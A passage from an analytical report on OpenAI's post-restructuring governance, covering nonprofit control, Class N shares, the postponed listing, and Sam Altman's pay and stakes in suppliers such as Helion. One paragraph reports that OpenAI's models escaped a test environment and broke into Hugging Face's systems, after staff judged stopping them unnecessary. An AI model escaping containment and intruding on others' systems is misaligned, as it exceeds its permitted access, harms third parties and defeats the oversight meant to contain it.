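| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Dropped | The nonprofit has no special right to it, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes it |
| Stop-and-assist promise | Partly kept | The PBC has adopted the Charter, but its certificate of incorporation does not contain the promise |

The open letter's organisers were a little more generous about the last item. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts the promise as kept, but says it would need to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally. Overall, the organisers judged the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. They regretted that the PBC's directors need not put the mission first in other areas where profit might conflict with it, such as lobbying.

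California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". This fairly describes the safety terms, but it is harder to apply to the two safeguards that were dropped, which both concerned who would own the wealth and technology that AGI might produce.

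### Whether the nonprofit uses its powers

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came the following spring, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had held up other releases. He did not say which models were involved or how much the delays cost the company.

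In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not for Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the term on safety decisions. The incident is good evidence of weak monitoring but much weaker evidence that anyone put shareholders first. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

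The same review found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the company. OpenAI did meet the deadline for adding a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreements, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

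### Class N shares and the postponed listing

The nonprofit's power over the PBC's board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its 26% stake. New investment can dilute the stake without affecting the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. The PBC cannot issue more Class N shares without the nonprofit's approval.

Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, criticised this arrangement in July 2026, after OpenAI filed its first paperwork for a stock market listing. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. They warned that shareholders would be buying into a company whose controlling owner must put its mission above the share price. Their coalition of more than 50 organisations asked the Securities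 and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed these risks.

The separation that worries Aguilar and Bracy on behalf of investors also protects the mission, since the nonprofit would otherwise lose influence every time the company raised money. The more serious problem for the mission is who exercises the power. Not for Private Gain noted in 2025 that if most of the nonprofit's directors are really loyal to the company, Class N mainly strengthens those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit's board can also give up its Class N shares.

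Aguilar and Bracy also claimed that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Moelis did analyse the transaction for Delaware, but Delaware's announcement gives no valuation, so the public still cannot check whether 26% was a fair exchange. Aguilar and Bracy added that California had confirmed, in response to a public records request, that it was still investigating OpenAI, but they did not say what the investigation concerned.

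On September 11, 2026, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year. In an interview reported by Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, he cited "everything happening with safety" and said, "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." He defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure" by saying the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

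The delay is consistent with putting the mission first, but it also had a commercial explanation. The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, largely because shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had jumped when it went public and then fallen sharply. OpenAI could also still raise billions of dollars privately, as it did in November, so waiting probably cost its shareholders little.

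## Altman's pay, missing equity and outside investments

Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, so postponing the stock listing did not directly cost him any money. This is very unusual for a founder who runs a technology company, and critics disagree about whether it is reassuring. Some feared that a large grant of shares would give him a reason to put profit before the mission. Others argue that his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are the greater temptation.

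### Salary and equity

The salary most often attributed to Altman is $76,001. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024) took the figure from the nonprofit's tax return for 2023 and quoted his remark that he gets "whatever the minimum for health insurance is". Fore (2026) repeated the outdated figure in February 2026 in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. ProPublica's database page on the nonprofit's returns, *Openai Inc*, shows $113,674 for 2024. Almost all of the increase was in "other" compensation, which normally covers benefits such as health insurance. Slashdot's account of the 2025 return doesn't give Altman's pay.

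Altman's reported pay from 2016 to 2024 totals about $422,000, none of it from the nonprofit itself. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, earned $1.9 million in 2016 alone. Altman's salary is not a plausible example of private gain.

The returns leave out equity, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, and most of the money at OpenAI is in equity. Fore puts the average stock-based pay of OpenAI's 4,000 employees at $1.5 million. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he held no equity in the company, and has repeated this many times since.

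The one small exception is an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman was running when he co-founded OpenAI. He confirms it in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If he already had it in 2023, his answer to the Senate was accurate about direct shares but incomplete. He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start, and later gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. These were presumably interests in other companies, since OpenAI had no shares to give.

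In September 2024, when OpenAI was raising money at a $150 billion valuation, Bloomberg reported that the company might give Altman a 7% stake. Fortune (2024) valued such a stake at about $10 billion. Altman denied at a staff meeting that he was about to receive a large stake. Fortune (2024) reported that he and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the same meeting that investors were concerned about his having no stake. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*, board chair Bret Taylor said the board had discussed paying Altman in equity but had not discussed figures or made a decision.

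The recapitalization of October 2025 gave employees ordinary stock but gave Altman none, and no later grant to him is publicly known. The independent compensation committee that California required would decide on any future grant.

*Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports an interview that Vanity Fair recorded on September 11, 2026, and published in October. In it, Altman confirmed that he had no direct equity and described the Y Combinator interest as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". He called turning down equity a mistake, because most people do not think about the world that way, and said that not having it had become a "big trust-destroying thing". This is believable, because people who cannot find the usual financial motive tend to look for a hidden one, and a court exhibit had by then pointed to possible ones.

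### Stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman was rich before OpenAI had much revenue. In *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company*, Burleigh (2025) credits his fortune, then about $1.9 billion, to early investments in companies such as Uber, Airbnb and Reddit. Critics focus on the investments that overlap with his job.

On May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) gives the main values as of December 31, 2025. The three largest holdings total nearly $2.6 billion. About two thirds of that is in Helion, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant.

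| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreements on future electricity, 2024 and March 2026 |
| Stripe (financial software) | $633 million | A business deal |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | A business deal |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (social media) | Sold by the end of 2025; worth over $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024 | $200 million content deal, 2024 |

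A large deal can involve a small conflict of interest. The Cerebras contract is enormous, but Altman's stake in the company was tiny. Its value has since risen more than sixfold, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese-language article relaying Wall Street Journal reporting. Even so, the stake would be worth only about $20 million, which is little to someone with billions. Helion is the opposite case. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from it, yet he owns roughly a third of the company, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

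Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, became its chairman that year and put in another $375 million in 2021. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were discussing a larger agreement.

The most serious allegation appears in a House Oversight Committee letter to Altman (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The letter says he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. At that price, his stake would have been worth around $10 billion. Wallstreetcn reports that the plan was dropped after strong internal objections at OpenAI.

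In June 2026, according to the same article, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion, which made Altman's stake worth at least $4.1 billion. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI, so the price it paid is not fully independent evidence of Helion's value. Even so, that price was less than half what Altman had reportedly wanted OpenAI to pay. If the $15.5 billion valuation was right, OpenAI would have overpaid by about $280 million.

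### Disclosure and recusal

Taylor says in Altman's defence that he disclosed these ties and stayed out of OpenAI's decisions on Helion. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign the agreement. Companies commonly handle conflicts of interest through disclosure and recusal. The practical justification is that an AI company needs chips, electricity and data, and a chief executive who spent years investing in startups will probably have backed some of the suppliers.

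The defence depends on what recusal covered. When Molo asked, Altman said it applied to "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". It did not stop him from suggesting Helion or recommending it to the board. He also acknowledged that securing energy and computing power took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, work he did while chairman of Helion. The board could reject a proposal, but the staff who assessed it knew that their chief executive wanted it and would profit. According to the committee's letter, some of them avoided an internal chat channel about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court.

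Altman's answer about the Reddit deal is better. He said that it came out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, and that the board was to approve any final terms. Molo still called it an "obvious conflict".

Disclosure may also have come late. The committee cites reporting that the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew little about his investments and could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. After his return, a new board set up an audit committee to review such conflicts. OpenAI has not published details of the audit committee's work, so outsiders have to rely on Taylor's account of how well it functions.

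In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which names Altman as the signing officer, the nonprofit answered "No" when asked whether it had done business with its officers or with companies they control. That answer can be correct even if Altman has a conflict of interest. The form sets the threshold for control at 35%, and Altman owns about a third of Helion. The question also covers only the nonprofit's own transactions, and Helion's agreement was presumably with the business.

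OpenAI's 2019 voting rule for directors had a similar gap, because it covered stakes in the subsidiary but not stakes in suppliers.

### The letters from Congress and ten states

The House Oversight Committee's letter is dated May 8, 2026, four days before Altman testified. The committee's chairman, James Comer, wrote that it was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of startups in which they have invested. He asked for a briefing from one of OpenAI's senior lawyers or another relevant officer, and for all documents since 2015 on OpenAI's audit committee and conflict-of-interest policies. The deadline was May 22. The letter did not accuse Altman of breaking the law.

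On May 12, ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to apply especially strict scrutiny to OpenAI's filings for a stock market listing. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* and Reuters both list Montana, which led the group, and Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. The Decoder counted only six states, all of which are on that list.

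The state legal leaders who sought an SEC probe of OpenAI's public offering accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". Self-dealing means using a position in one organisation to benefit one's own financial interests elsewhere. They were concerned about investors rather than the charity. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), they warned that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, because many of them invest through pooled funds that would include the company. They wanted OpenAI to disclose its executives' conflicts and transactions so that investors could judge the risk. The SEC declined to comment.

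Altman's testimony confirms the central facts about Helion, including the size of his stake and his role in bringing the company to OpenAI's board. Neither letter proves self-dealing, and both rely heavily on press reports. The verdict in Musk's case did not settle the question either.

### Whether equity would improve his incentives

Investors usually want a chief executive to have "skin in the game", as Fortune (2024) puts it. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, told the magazine that investors would typically worry if a chief executive's interests were not aligned with theirs. By this argument, Altman can gain from a deal that is good for Helion and bad for OpenAI, and he has no OpenAI shares that would lose value as a result.

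People who care most about the nonprofit's mission worry instead about the alignment with investors that Harrison wants. They want a leader who will sometimes accept lower profits for the sake of safety or public benefit, and with a large shareholding Altman would lose money by doing so.

Two hypothetical cases help compare these arguments. In the first, a chief executive with a $1.7 billion stake in a supplier arranges a deal that costs OpenAI $100 million in value and raises the value of his stake by 10%. In the second, he delays a product for safety reasons, and OpenAI loses $10 billion in value.

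| Invented case | Chief executive with no OpenAI equity | Chief executive with 7% of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier deal | Gains $170 million | Gains $170 million and loses $7 million |
| Safety delay | Loses nothing | Loses $700 million |

Equity does very little to discourage the supplier deal, which would earn the chief executive $170 million and cost OpenAI $100 million. If he owned 7% of OpenAI, his share of the loss would be $7 million, leaving him $163 million ahead. He would lose money only if the deal cost OpenAI more than $2.4 billion. Even if he owned the whole company, he would come out $70 million ahead. In the second case, however, the same 7% gives him a strong reason not to delay the product.

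If OpenAI had granted Altman 7% after the recapitalization and later fundraising had not diluted it, the stake would be worth $87.5 billion at the November 2026 valuation, more than 20 times the June estimate for his Helion stake. It would be by far his largest financial interest. Critics are right that his outside stakes give him a bad incentive, but equity is a poor remedy because it would give him a new reason to resist costly safety decisions. It would be better for him to sell the outside stakes, or for the board to keep him out of deals involving those companies from the moment they are first suggested.

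These simplified cases assume that the chief executive decides alone, but a board can stop a bad deal. They also treat the safety delay as a pure loss, although a serious accident could cost a shareholder far more. Equity might therefore encourage some caution, but only about harms that would reduce the company's value. A chief executive without OpenAI shares might also lose something from a delay. Altman has a stake in Helion, which hopes to power AI data centres, so a general slowdown in AI could reduce the value of that stake.

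The largest omission is any motive other than money. Altman told Vanity Fair that he used to be very motivated by money but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. If so, he could lose a great deal from a safety delay that let a rival take the lead, even without equity. He would also have to justify the delay to thousands of employees who do own stock, and whose support helped him regain his job in 2023.
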